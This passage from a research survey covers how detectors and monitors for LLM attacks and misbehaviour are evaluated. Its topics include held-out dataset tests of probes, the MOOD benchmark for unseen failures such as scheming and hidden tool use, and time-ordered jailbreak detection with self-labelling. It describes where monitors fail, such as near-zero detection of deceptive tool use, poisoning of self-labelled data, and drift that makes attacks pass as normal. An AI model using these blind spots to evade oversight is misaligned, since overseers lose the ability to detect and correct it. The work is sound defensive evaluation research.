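If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets and 0.1 without jayavibhav, its retention is at most 0.05, so nearly all its influence depends on that dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama were shortcuts (28%), and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). On Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

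Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts, so they looked like signs of an attack. Only the retraining showed that they depended on particular datasets.

### Attempts to repair the detector

If dataset shortcuts were a separate layer on top of real attack detection, removing them should help. Fomin tried seven repairs, six on Llama and the last on Gemma:

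| Repair | Change in overall held-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the detector against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from large datasets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
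| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Switch off the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of the attempts came close to closing the gap. Deleting directions was the most informative. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points on average), so the directions that identify a dataset also carry some information about attacks. Large changes on individual datasets partly cancel out in the overall figure, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

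Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcut features cause the gap. Switching off all 14 on Llama barely changed the average held-out AUC on the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. If those features were the cause, held-out performance should have improved. Other features seem to carry the same information, so removing a few has little effect. The study shows that the gap exists and that the detector can exploit dataset identity, but not how much of the gap comes from doing so. Part of it could come from differences between the attacks, or between the datasets' criteria for what counts as malicious.

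Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, got closer to the cause by editing the prompts. They trained probes on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, much as in the toy example. Then they had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in the harmful prompts while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. The probes had been reacting to the phrasing of the harmful dataset more than to its subject.

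These probes also did far worse on other datasets than Fomin's did. Their accuracy exceeded 98% on the training sources but fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on HarmBench and AdvBench. A probe trained with only one harmless dataset gets no examples of harmless prompts phrased like harmful requests, so nothing in its training teaches it to tell the two apart. Fomin's more varied training data probably explains some of the difference between the studies. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the underlying models were right at least 96% of the time on both datasets, so a lack of knowledge in the models doesn't explain the drop.

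### Comparison with existing detectors

A held-out score of 0.912 could still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama probe, always tested on datasets missing from its training, with two of Meta's released detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, and with Llama-3.1-8B prompted to act as a judge. Each pair of rows below has the same false alarm rate on harmless datasets:

| Detector | False alarms | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
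|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

The probe does best when an operator can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 3% or more. At those rates it catches more than twice as many indirect injections as Llama Guard, though Llama Guard is far better at catching the harmful requests it was built to recognise. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 beats the probe on three of the four kinds of attack, including, contrary to the paper's introduction, indirect injections. The probe can also read the tool definitions in InjecAgent, which Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard can't represent. It caught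 94.5% of those attacks with 4.4% false alarms, against 21.5% for the judge.

The judge's results depend heavily on its instructions. In a separate comparison of four prompts, its detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the prompt that reached 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs. Of two released classifiers trained specifically on prompt injections, ProtectAI's caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts, while deepset's caught almost all of them but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

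Fomin controlled only the probe's training data, so the released detectors may have been trained on some of the test datasets. If so, the comparison overstates how well they perform on unseen data.

### Unseen kinds of misbehaviour

Holding out data is harder for monitors of a model's own behaviour. Companies train their monitors on large safety datasets that they don't publish, so an outsider can't tell which failures are new to a given monitor. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The training set excludes seven kinds of failure, and each of these has its own test set.

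The main monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined it with detectors of unfamiliar input, which ask only whether a conversation resembles the safe training data. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text. Another uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of typical safe conversations, allowing for how much each direction normally varies. The combined score is

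$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce detection of familiar failures, and so never tuned it on the unseen ones. These are the detection rates for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations:

| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
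|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

The paper's main result is a rise in the average from 39% to 45%, but those averages include the familiar failures. Over the seven unseen kinds, the average rises from about 31% to 39%. The variation between kinds of failure is more informative than either average. A guard model that catches nine in ten familiar failures also catches most attempts to control the user, which resemble its training data in form, but almost none of the deceptive tool use or insecure code. Adding detectors of unfamiliar input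 helps most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with these three kinds.

Adding Mahalanobis distance improved detection but also produced more false positives. The monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone had flagged none. After Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, this fell to 7.6%, with no loss of detection. The fix needs only a few examples, but someone has to notice each new kind of harmless traffic and confirm that it is harmless.

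Training on a greater variety of failures does not ensure that a guard model will detect new kinds. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the seven kinds and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six narrower models, each trained on just one extra kind, counting a failure as caught if at least one of the six detected it. The broadly trained model did much better on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool use (41% against 24%), but no better on sycophancy and somewhat worse on jailbreaks (61% against 69%). The comparison favours the narrower models, because each had its own allowance of 1% false alarms, but the broadly trained model still detected only 2% of insecure code.

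### Unseen attack methods and unseen models

In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) held out attack methods instead of datasets. They assembled 40 methods in eight categories of five, including adversarial suffixes, long manipulative conversations, poisoned documents and backdoors planted in training, and ran them on five open models. They kept related prompts and conversations on the same side of each split. Their detector, MechAudit, tracks activations through all the model's layers and raises an alarm if the pattern resembles known attacks or is far from those seen in harmless use.

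| Held out from training | AUC | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack method | 0.993 | 81.1% | 0.70% |
| A whole category of attacks | 0.993 | 78.1% | 0.66% |
| A category and the model under attack | 0.915 | 5.0% | 0.69% |

MechAudit loses only three points when a whole attack category is held out, so it has learned something that quite different attacks share. On an unfamiliar model, the AUC of 0.915 shows that attacks still tend to score higher than harmless prompts, but the threshold carried over from other models is so strict that MechAudit misses 95% of attacks. An operator could avoid most of these misses by collecting harmless prompts on the new model and resetting the threshold. Until then, the old score is a poor guide to how well MechAudit detects attacks on the new model.

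Guo and colleagues stress coverage of every attack method over average detection rates, since an attacker can pick whichever method works. A simple classifier using only fragments of text detected 92.7% of attacks by unseen methods on average, more than MechAudit, but it detected none by one of the methods. MechAudit detected at least 50.4% of attacks by each method. That minimum is an average over the five models, and detection was much worse for some combinations of method and model. MechAudit caught none of the attacks using one kind of backdoor on Qwen3-4B, and 4.5% of those using another on Llama-3.2-3B.

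The text classifier's high average also suggests that many of the 40 methods leave similar traces in the wording. If so, holding out one method removes less than it seems to, because similar ones remain in the training data.

### What counts as unseen

Every held-out test depends on a judgement about which cases belong together. Fomin also tried holding out whole categories of attack. Detection of harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset held out to 44.6% with both AdvBench and HarmBench held out, because training on either one had improved detection on the other. Detection of jailbreaks and indirect injections changed by a percentage point or less. Fomin accepts that LODO understates the problem when datasets were built in the same way, and may understate or overstate it when they don't resemble real traffic.

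At the other extreme, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was held out in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks and raised no false alarms. The four families share one narrow goal, which makes transfer between them easier. The harmless prompts also came from the same pool in training and testing, so a detector that had only learned to recognise that pool would have passed too. To expose this shortcut, the tester must also hold out harmless sources, as LODO does.

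New attack text alone doesn't make a test case new. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined the published training data of PIGuard, the filter that blocked AgentDojo's standard attack but caused many tasks to fail. The data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and code. PIGuard detected 95.1% of the BIPIA injections that were absent from its training data, at a 1% false-alarm rate. On AgentDojo, it detected 2.1%. The new BIPIA attacks came from the same generator as those in the training data and appeared in the same kinds of document, so they tested little that was new.

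PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the rest, so having seen the wording gave it no advantage there. Horizon-Labs' detector, the best of the fifteen on tool outputs, had trained on inputs of that form but on no data from the benchmarks. To learn how a detector handles new settings, testers should therefore hold out forms of input, such as tool outputs or emails, as well as lists of attacks.

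Public attack datasets circulate widely online, so the pretraining data of a detector's underlying language model may include them even if the detector's developer held them out. Feng and colleagues concede that their seven failures aren't new to the pretrained models, but argue that a monitor learns what counts as unsafe from later training. The near-zero results on three of the sets support this argument. A high score on a held-out public dataset is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either generalisation or exposure during pretraining.

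No attacker responds to the detector in any of these tests. Fomin says that LODO doesn't measure robustness to adaptive attackers, and Guo and colleagues restrict their claims to attackers who ignore the monitor. LLMail's attacks come from a contest in which people adapted their injections to the defences they faced, but those were not the detectors tested here. The Llama probe caught 71.4% of these attacks when LLMail was held out, and it would presumably have caught fewer if people had been working against it.

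LODO also doesn't account for when datasets were released. AdvBench appeared in 2023 and LLMail in 2025, so a detector tested on AdvBench has trained on attacks from two years later. Developers don't have that advantage when they have to release a detector before the next attacks exist.

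## The case for testing in order of time

A test in order of time keeps later attacks out of a detector's training data. The tester picks a cut-off date, trains the detector only on attacks and normal cases from before that date, and tests it on later ones. If $t(x)$ is the date of case $x$, the rule is

$$\max_{x \in \text{training}} t(x) \;<\; \min_{x \in \text{test}} t(x)$$

A random split breaks this rule, and the effect can be large because attacks come in families. Suppose a jailbreak template first appears in June, and people use it five times before the end of the year, each time with a different harmful request. A developer randomly assigns each of the year's prompts to the training set with 80% probability. If one of the five prompts lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is $1 - 0.2^4$, or 99.8%. A detector released in May would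 have trained on none of them.

The test also needs data with dates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that most security benchmarks have no usable dates, and that a single snapshot can't show drift however the tester splits it.

### The precedent in malware detection

Malware researchers dealt with this problem first. Papers on Android malware had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, which suggested that the problem was nearly solved. The F1 score combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are attacks:

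$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that unrealistic tests had inflated these scores. They collected 129,728 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016, trained detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on the rest. They proposed three constraints for such tests:

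1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can do well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions that they call.
3. The share of malware in the test matches the share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The third constraint matters because precision depends on how common attacks are. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases has an F1 score of 0.71 if 10% of the cases are attacks, and 0.89 if 90% are.

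Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of split on two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, with 10% malware in both training and test:

| Training and test apps | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test apps older than training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
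| All three constraints met | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Testing in order of time would not have exposed the problem by itself, because the score also depended on the share of malware in the test set. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on a set of apps that was 90% malware and tested it on later apps. It scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were.

They also introduced a measure of how well a detector lasts. If $q_k$ is its score in month $k$ of a test lasting $N$ months, the area under time (AUT) is an average in which the first and last months count half:

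$$\text{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2} q_N}{N-1}$$

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7. AUT depends on the length of the test, and it can hide changes over time in which detector performs better. Over 24 months, a deep-learning detector had a higher AUT (0.64) than DREBIN (0.58), but DREBIN did better for the first few months. An operator who planned to retrain every few months might reasonably have chosen DREBIN.

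Retraining on a few human labels recovered much of the loss. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues added the correct labels for the 1% of apps about which DREBIN was least certain. This took 709 labels over two years and raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 test apps raised it to 0.82.

More recent tests show that the speed of decay varies widely. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of an established malware detector fell only from 0.948 on samples from mid-2023 to 0.905 on samples from the second half of 2024. *DRIFT* (2026) tests detectors of software-generated malicious domain names, year by year up to 2025. The detectors missed sharply more of these names as the gap between training and test grew, and even those trained on recent data got much worse within a year or two. By contrast, *PP3D* (2025) reports that a detector of scam web pages caught 97.8% of attacks collected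 well after its training, at a 1% false alarm rate. However, the 500 harmless test images seem to come from the same collection run as the harmless training images, so only the attacks were later.

Meeting the three constraints doesn't guarantee a stable result either. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two Android datasets that both meet them and cover the same years, 2014 to 2018. Five detectors all scored higher on one dataset than on the other. The choice of cut-off date mattered too. These are the AUTs of two detectors on the harder dataset, after one year of training and one year of testing:

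| Test year | DREBIN | MalScan |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

A study that tested only on data from 2018 would have ranked MalScan first. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend moving the cut-off forward through the data and reporting the mean and spread of the results.

### A dated set of jailbreaks

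*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of test to jailbreak detectors. Its dataset holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks are universal, meaning one template works with many harmful requests. Each jailbreak is a single message, and people rather than algorithms wrote the templates.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. No record exists of how often people used each template, so Piet and colleagues estimated this from net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) in 188 archived snapshots of the site, interpolating between snapshots. A template enters the dataset on the day it received the most net votes, which they treat as the day it became widely known.

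They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day, choosing at random each time between two kinds of simulated user. Novices pick well-known templates, and experienced users pick those that are gaining votes. If template $i$ has $v_i$ net votes and is gaining $\dot v_i$ a day, the probabilities are

$$p_i^{\text{novice}} = \frac{\max(v_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(v_j, 0)}, \qquad p_i^{\text{experienced}} = \frac{\max(\dot v_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(\dot v_j, 0)}$$

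Suppose the site lists only two templates. The old one has 900 votes and gains one a day, while the new one has 100 and gains nine a day. A novice picks the new template 10% of the time and an experienced user picks it 90% of the time. On average, the new template therefore makes up half of the day's attacks.

The other 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. Piet and colleagues relabelled it because many of its supposed jailbreaks were role-play stories or worked for only one request. They added a different harmful request to each template that lacked one, so that a detector couldn't do well by memorising requests.

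The harmless prompts come from the same months of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. To find jailbreaks among them, Piet and colleagues had a model answer every prompt and used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag harmful answers. They then read the roughly 1,200 prompts that produced flagged answers and found 54 jailbreaks.

### Decay and self-labelling

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A random split would have put uses of nearly every template in both the training and test sets, and probably have hidden most of this rise.

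They then tried to keep the detector current without further human work, by a method called self-labelling:

1. Train the detector on the first month, with human labels.
2. Let it label the next week's prompts.
3. Retrain it on all the data so far, treating its own labels as correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 every week.

For comparison, they also retrained a detector every week with the true labels, which would cost far too much in practice. These are the detection rates over the whole test:

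| Detector | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-labelling did as well as perfect labelling. It clearly helped at the stricter threshold of 0.1% false alarms, where it cut missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%. The evidence is weaker at 1% false alarms, because the fixed detector's result has a margin of error of two percentage points over ten runs. In the last month alone, the fixed detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at 0.1% false alarms, compared with 99.7% for self-labelling. Retraining once a month worked as well as retraining once a week.

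Piet and colleagues attribute this success to slow drift. If a new template resembles old ones closely enough for the current detector to flag it, its first uses enter the training data with the right label, and the next detector recognises the template more confidently. The way they built the dataset also helps, because most attacks in a typical week repeat templates from earlier weeks. The 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat use only 74 templates, or about 40 uses each.

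### When self-labelling fails

A detector that labels its own training data also learns from its mistakes as if they were correct. If it misses a new template, the next version trains on that template as an example of a harmless prompt. (An attacker could exploit this deliberately, by poisoning the training data.) The quality of the first detector therefore matters a great deal. Piet and colleagues repeated the test with only one week of human labels to start from:

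| Detector | At 1% false alarms | At 0.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first week | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Own labels, retrained weekly | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Own labels, retrained monthly | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Own labels, retrained every two months | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| True labels, retrained weekly | 99.8% | 99.8% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the self-labelling detector did half a point worse than the one that was never retrained, but this difference comes from single runs and could easily be noise. At 0.3%, self-labelling still helped with weekly retraining, but not with retraining every two months. The gap between self-labelling and retraining on true labels is more informative, because self-labelling had closed that gap completely when it started from a month of data.

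The self-labelling detector's results also suggest that it went wrong by training on its own errors. Loosening the threshold from 0.3% to 1% false alarms barely raised its detection rate, so it was giving most of the missed jailbreaks very low scores. It couldn't reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

Retraining on less data lowered detection even after a full month of human labels. When Piet and colleagues kept only the half of each week's prompts about which the detector was least certain, detection at 1% false alarms fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as for the fixed detector. With the least certain tenth, it fell to 96.8%. In the malware tests, by contrast, retraining on uncertain cases worked very well because the detectors received correct labels for them. A self-labelling detector has to use its own labels, which are least reliable for those cases.

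The effect of self-labelling also depended on the model. It raised the detection rate of a smaller model, TinyLlama, from 93.5% to only 94.6%, while true labels raised it to 99.7%. When Piet and colleagues froze the Llama model and trained only a classifier on top of it, self-labelling lowered detection from 96.4% to 95.6%. True labels raised it to 99.9%, so this version could learn the new jailbreaks when someone identified them.

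### Active monitoring

Self-labelling can't be expected to find an attack that looks nothing like the earlier ones. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second defence, active monitoring, which ignores what a jailbreak looks like and tests what it does. It relies on the fact that a universal jailbreak works with many harmful requests:

1. Check whether the model's answer to a prompt was harmful, and ignore the prompt if it wasn't.
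2. Use a language model to separate the suspected template from the request inside it.
3. Put ten other harmful requests into the template, each asking for a different kind of harm, and send the results to a test model.
4. Count the kinds of harm in the answers, and flag the template if there are at least five.

Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful answers avoids a common error, because a long story written to extract one particular answer may keep producing that answer whatever request the monitor inserts. All ten answers would then be harmful in the same way, so the count would be one. If the template has no effect, the test model refuses and the count stays near zero.

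On the dated jailbreaks, active monitoring was worse than the updating detector. At a 1% false alarm rate it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, and 81.5% of all attempts. The comparison reversed for two families of automated attack that do not appear in the dataset, AutoDAN and the suffix attack GCG:

| Attack | Active monitoring | Updating detector |
|---|---|---|
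| AutoDAN, attacks that produced a harmful answer | 51% | 10% |
| AutoDAN, all attempts | 40% | 9% |
| GCG, attacks that produced a harmful answer | 79% | 14% |
| GCG, all attempts | 59% | 12% |

A detector that scored 99.8% in a nine-month test in order of time missed about nine in ten attacks of a new kind. It had no opportunity to retrain on these attacks, but retraining on its own labels would probably not have helped, because it would have labelled most of them as harmless.

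Active monitoring acts only after the model has answered, and it needs ten more answers from the test model for each suspicious prompt. It also fails when it can't separate the template from the request, which happened with some of the nonsensical text in the automated attacks. Piet and colleagues think it raises too many false alarms to be used for retraining a detector automatically, and suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts. It could have caught about three quarters of the harmful jailbreaks that the updating detector missed.

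### How far the slow-drift result extends

The finding that jailbreaks drift slowly comes from human-written, universal, single-message jailbreaks in 2023. Piet and colleagues left out multi-turn jailbreaks, single-purpose jailbreaks and automated ones, although the automated attacks GCG and AutoDAN had both appeared by the end of that year. A time-ordered test that included these attacks from the month they appeared would have contained sudden changes as well as gradual ones.

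*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real users' jailbreaks had not become more complex over time, which is some independent evidence that ordinary users' jailbreaks change slowly. But the wording of jailbreaks can change while their complexity stays the same, and a detector may depend on the wording.

The simulation's assumptions also affect the speed of drift. Votes on a website are a rough measure of how much people use a template, and nobody has checked the even split between novices and experienced users against real traffic. New templates would spread faster if the simulation had a larger share of experienced users, or if templates entered the dataset when someone posted them rather than when their votes peaked.

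The jailbreaks and harmless prompts in JailbreaksOverTime also come from different sources, so a detector could partly be learning to recognise the source, as with the pooled datasets in held-out tests. Chow and colleagues demonstrated this problem in malware detection. When all the harmless apps came from one group of app markets and all the malware from another, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.90. When they swapped the markets in the test, its score fell to 0.08. Ordering the data by date does not prevent this problem, so the very high detection rates in JailbreaksOverTime may be too optimistic, even if the decline of the fixed detector is real.

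The test doesn't fully keep out knowledge of the future either. Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, so its training data may include jailbreaks from the test months. This would make the fixed detector look more durable than one built in early 2023 would be. Fixing the false alarm rate over the test period also requires knowing the scores of later harmless prompts, whereas an operator has to set the threshold using earlier ones. At a rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on only about 20 prompts in the whole dataset, or two in an average month.

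Finally, Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. As in the held-out tests, nobody wrote the recorded attacks to defeat the detector being tested. Keeping up with drift and resisting an adaptive attacker seem to be largely separate abilities. In a three-year test of malware detectors, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that no earlier method improved both.

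### Newer dated data

Tests of AI defences in order of time are still rare. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) still cites Piet and colleagues for evidence of decay over time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) inserts real jailbreaks into a stream of prompts from a chosen point onwards, but doesn't use their dates or establish that they are newer than the classifiers' training data.

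The closest thing to a recent forward test comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that put a guard model into production on 30 March 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested that version on six threats that appeared in its traffic between April and June. Three were jailbreak techniques, such as rewriting requests in classical Chinese, and three were kinds of harmful content, such as help with gambling. The model's F1 scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.84 on these threats, compared with 0.77 to 0.94 on six public benchmarks.

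Even the 0.84 for role-play jailbreaks is worse than it looks, because the model flagged 66.9% of the harmless role-play prompts as well as 97.4% of the jailbreaks. On gambling, it caught 42.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones.

These drops are much larger than the ones Piet and colleagues found, but the two tests measure different things. Ming and colleagues chose their six threats from fifteen that had got past the model, so the scores show how badly it could fail, not how it did on that spring's traffic as a whole. Not all six threats were new, since role-play was already a standard form of jailbreak in 2023. A threat can surface after the cut-off date because the developer had not covered it before.

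The largest dated collection, assembled by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *BrowseSafe++*, contains 32,187 prompt injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They built a web page around each injection and paired it with a copy of the page without the injection, which removes most of the difference in source between attacks and normal cases. They recorded the date of each injection because attacks change over time. However, they report no cut-off date separating training pages from test pages, so their detectors' high scores are not evidence of performance on later attacks. Anyone with the data could measure that performance by training a detector on earlier injections and testing it on later ones.

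Collections like this also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Chen and colleagues started from pages that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged, and kept those that a panel of language models judged to contain an injection. An injection that neither the classifier nor the list flagged would be missing from the data, however common it was. A detector can therefore appear to keep up with new attacks when the data contains only attacks that earlier detectors could recognise.

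A dated record also covers only one course of events. In JailbreaksOverTime, automated attacks never appear and old templates stay in use for months. A tester can't use it to find out whether the updating detector would have recovered from a sudden wave of suffix attacks in April 2023.

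## The case for many-round tests in which attacks and normal behaviour both change

A tester can rerun a simulation with different events, but not a dated record. In a many-round test, the tester steps through a simulated deployment, decides when new attacks and new legitimate behaviour appear, and lets the defence update along the way. The argument for changing both in the same run is that a detector that adapts quickly to new attacks may mistake new legitimate behaviour for an attack, while one that adapts quickly to new behaviour may come to accept attacks as normal.

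### Why separate tests are not enough

For a static detector, separate tests would do, because new attacks affect only its detection rate and new normal behaviour only its false alarm rate. An updating detector has a score $s_t$ and a threshold $\tau_t$ that depend on what it has learned so far:

$$(s_t, \tau_t) = U(\text{cases before round } t)$$

Here $U$ is the detector's update rule. The earlier cases include both attacks and normal behaviour, so a change in normal behaviour can now alter the detection rate, and new attacks can alter the false alarm rate.

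Suppose a monitor sums up each agent's behaviour in a single number and flags the agent when this number is more than 2 away from the agent's usual value. After each round, the monitor moves the usual value a fixed share $\alpha$ of the way towards the latest behaviour. An agent that has always been at 0 jumps to 3 and stays there, because the company has given it new work or an attacker has taken control of it. The monitor stops flagging the agent after $n$ rounds, where $n$ is the smallest whole number for which $3(1-\alpha)^n \leq 2$.

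| Share moved per round | If the change is legitimate | If the change is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | False alarms for 4 rounds | The monitor misses the attack after 4 rounds |
| 0.1% | False alarms for 406 rounds | The monitor flags the attack for 406 rounds |

Only a test that combines changing normal behaviour with new attacks shows that neither the fast nor the slow setting works. If only normal behaviour changes, the test favours the fast setting, and if there are only new attacks, it favours the slow one.

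Real detectors use more than one number, but they face the same problem. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) warns that the statistical baselines in common security-monitoring software may become less sensitive to persistent anomalous behaviour. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) tries to stop a detector from learning recurring anomalies as normal by letting it switch separate patterns of normal behaviour on and off. Old data is also a problem. *Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) discards old examples after a large drift because they no longer represent current behaviour, whereas most methods try to keep as much old knowledge as possible.

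It is often hard to tell whether a change in an AI agent's tools is an attack or normal. *MCPShield* (2026) monitors the outside servers that supply these tools, since a server may behave well at first and turn malicious later. Its instructions to the monitoring model include a warning that new domains or a different number of tools can be harmless.

Researchers have mostly studied changes in attacks or in normal behaviour, but not both together. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) defines adversarial drift as a change in the malicious class only. *CAShift* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on cloud systems, varies normal behaviour instead and finds that this considerably weakens detectors that read system logs.

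*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a guardrail on jailbreaks that arrived in waves. The guardrail picks out unfamiliar prompts as possible jailbreaks and trains on them. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best result on a new attack, and its median F1 score on the original kinds of prompt was still 85% at the end. The project grew out of work on a toll-road company's chatbot. If that company launched a new service, customers' questions about it would also be unfamiliar, and the guardrail might learn to block them. The test couldn't reveal this because the normal prompts never changed.

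### The 100-round protocol

Zhang and colleagues designed their test of OpenEvoShield around this conflict. In each round, a small team of agents works on a task by exchanging messages, and some of the agents are under an attacker's control. On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the compromised agents argue for a wrong answer. In two other settings, they misuse tools or poison the team's shared memory. The test has three phases:

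| Rounds | Attacks | Normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Stable | Stable |
| 31–70 | A new variant every five rounds, eight in all | Drifts |
| 71–100 | Four categories meant to be absent from earlier rounds | Continues to drift |

Six of the defences are static and train only on data from the first 30 rounds. One of them is INFA-Guard (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), built to distinguish attackers from "infected" agents, which are honest agents that the attackers have persuaded. Two other defences update throughout. The simpler one is INFA-Guard with continual retraining and a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for earlier attacks.

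The other is OpenEvoShield itself. It estimates separately how far attacks and normal behaviour have drifted, and uses the estimates to set two learning rates. The rate for its attack detectors is normally ten times the rate for its model of normal behaviour. This is meant to help it adapt quickly to new attacks while making it harder for an attack to pass as gradual change. It can also label a case "unknown" when no known class of attack fits.

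### Attack success by phase

Zhang and colleagues measured attack success after the agents had exchanged messages three times. These are the rates on CSQA for some of the defences:

| Defence | Rounds 1–30 | Rounds 31–70 | Rounds 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 65.3% | 73.8% |
| AgentSafe (static) | 55.6% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
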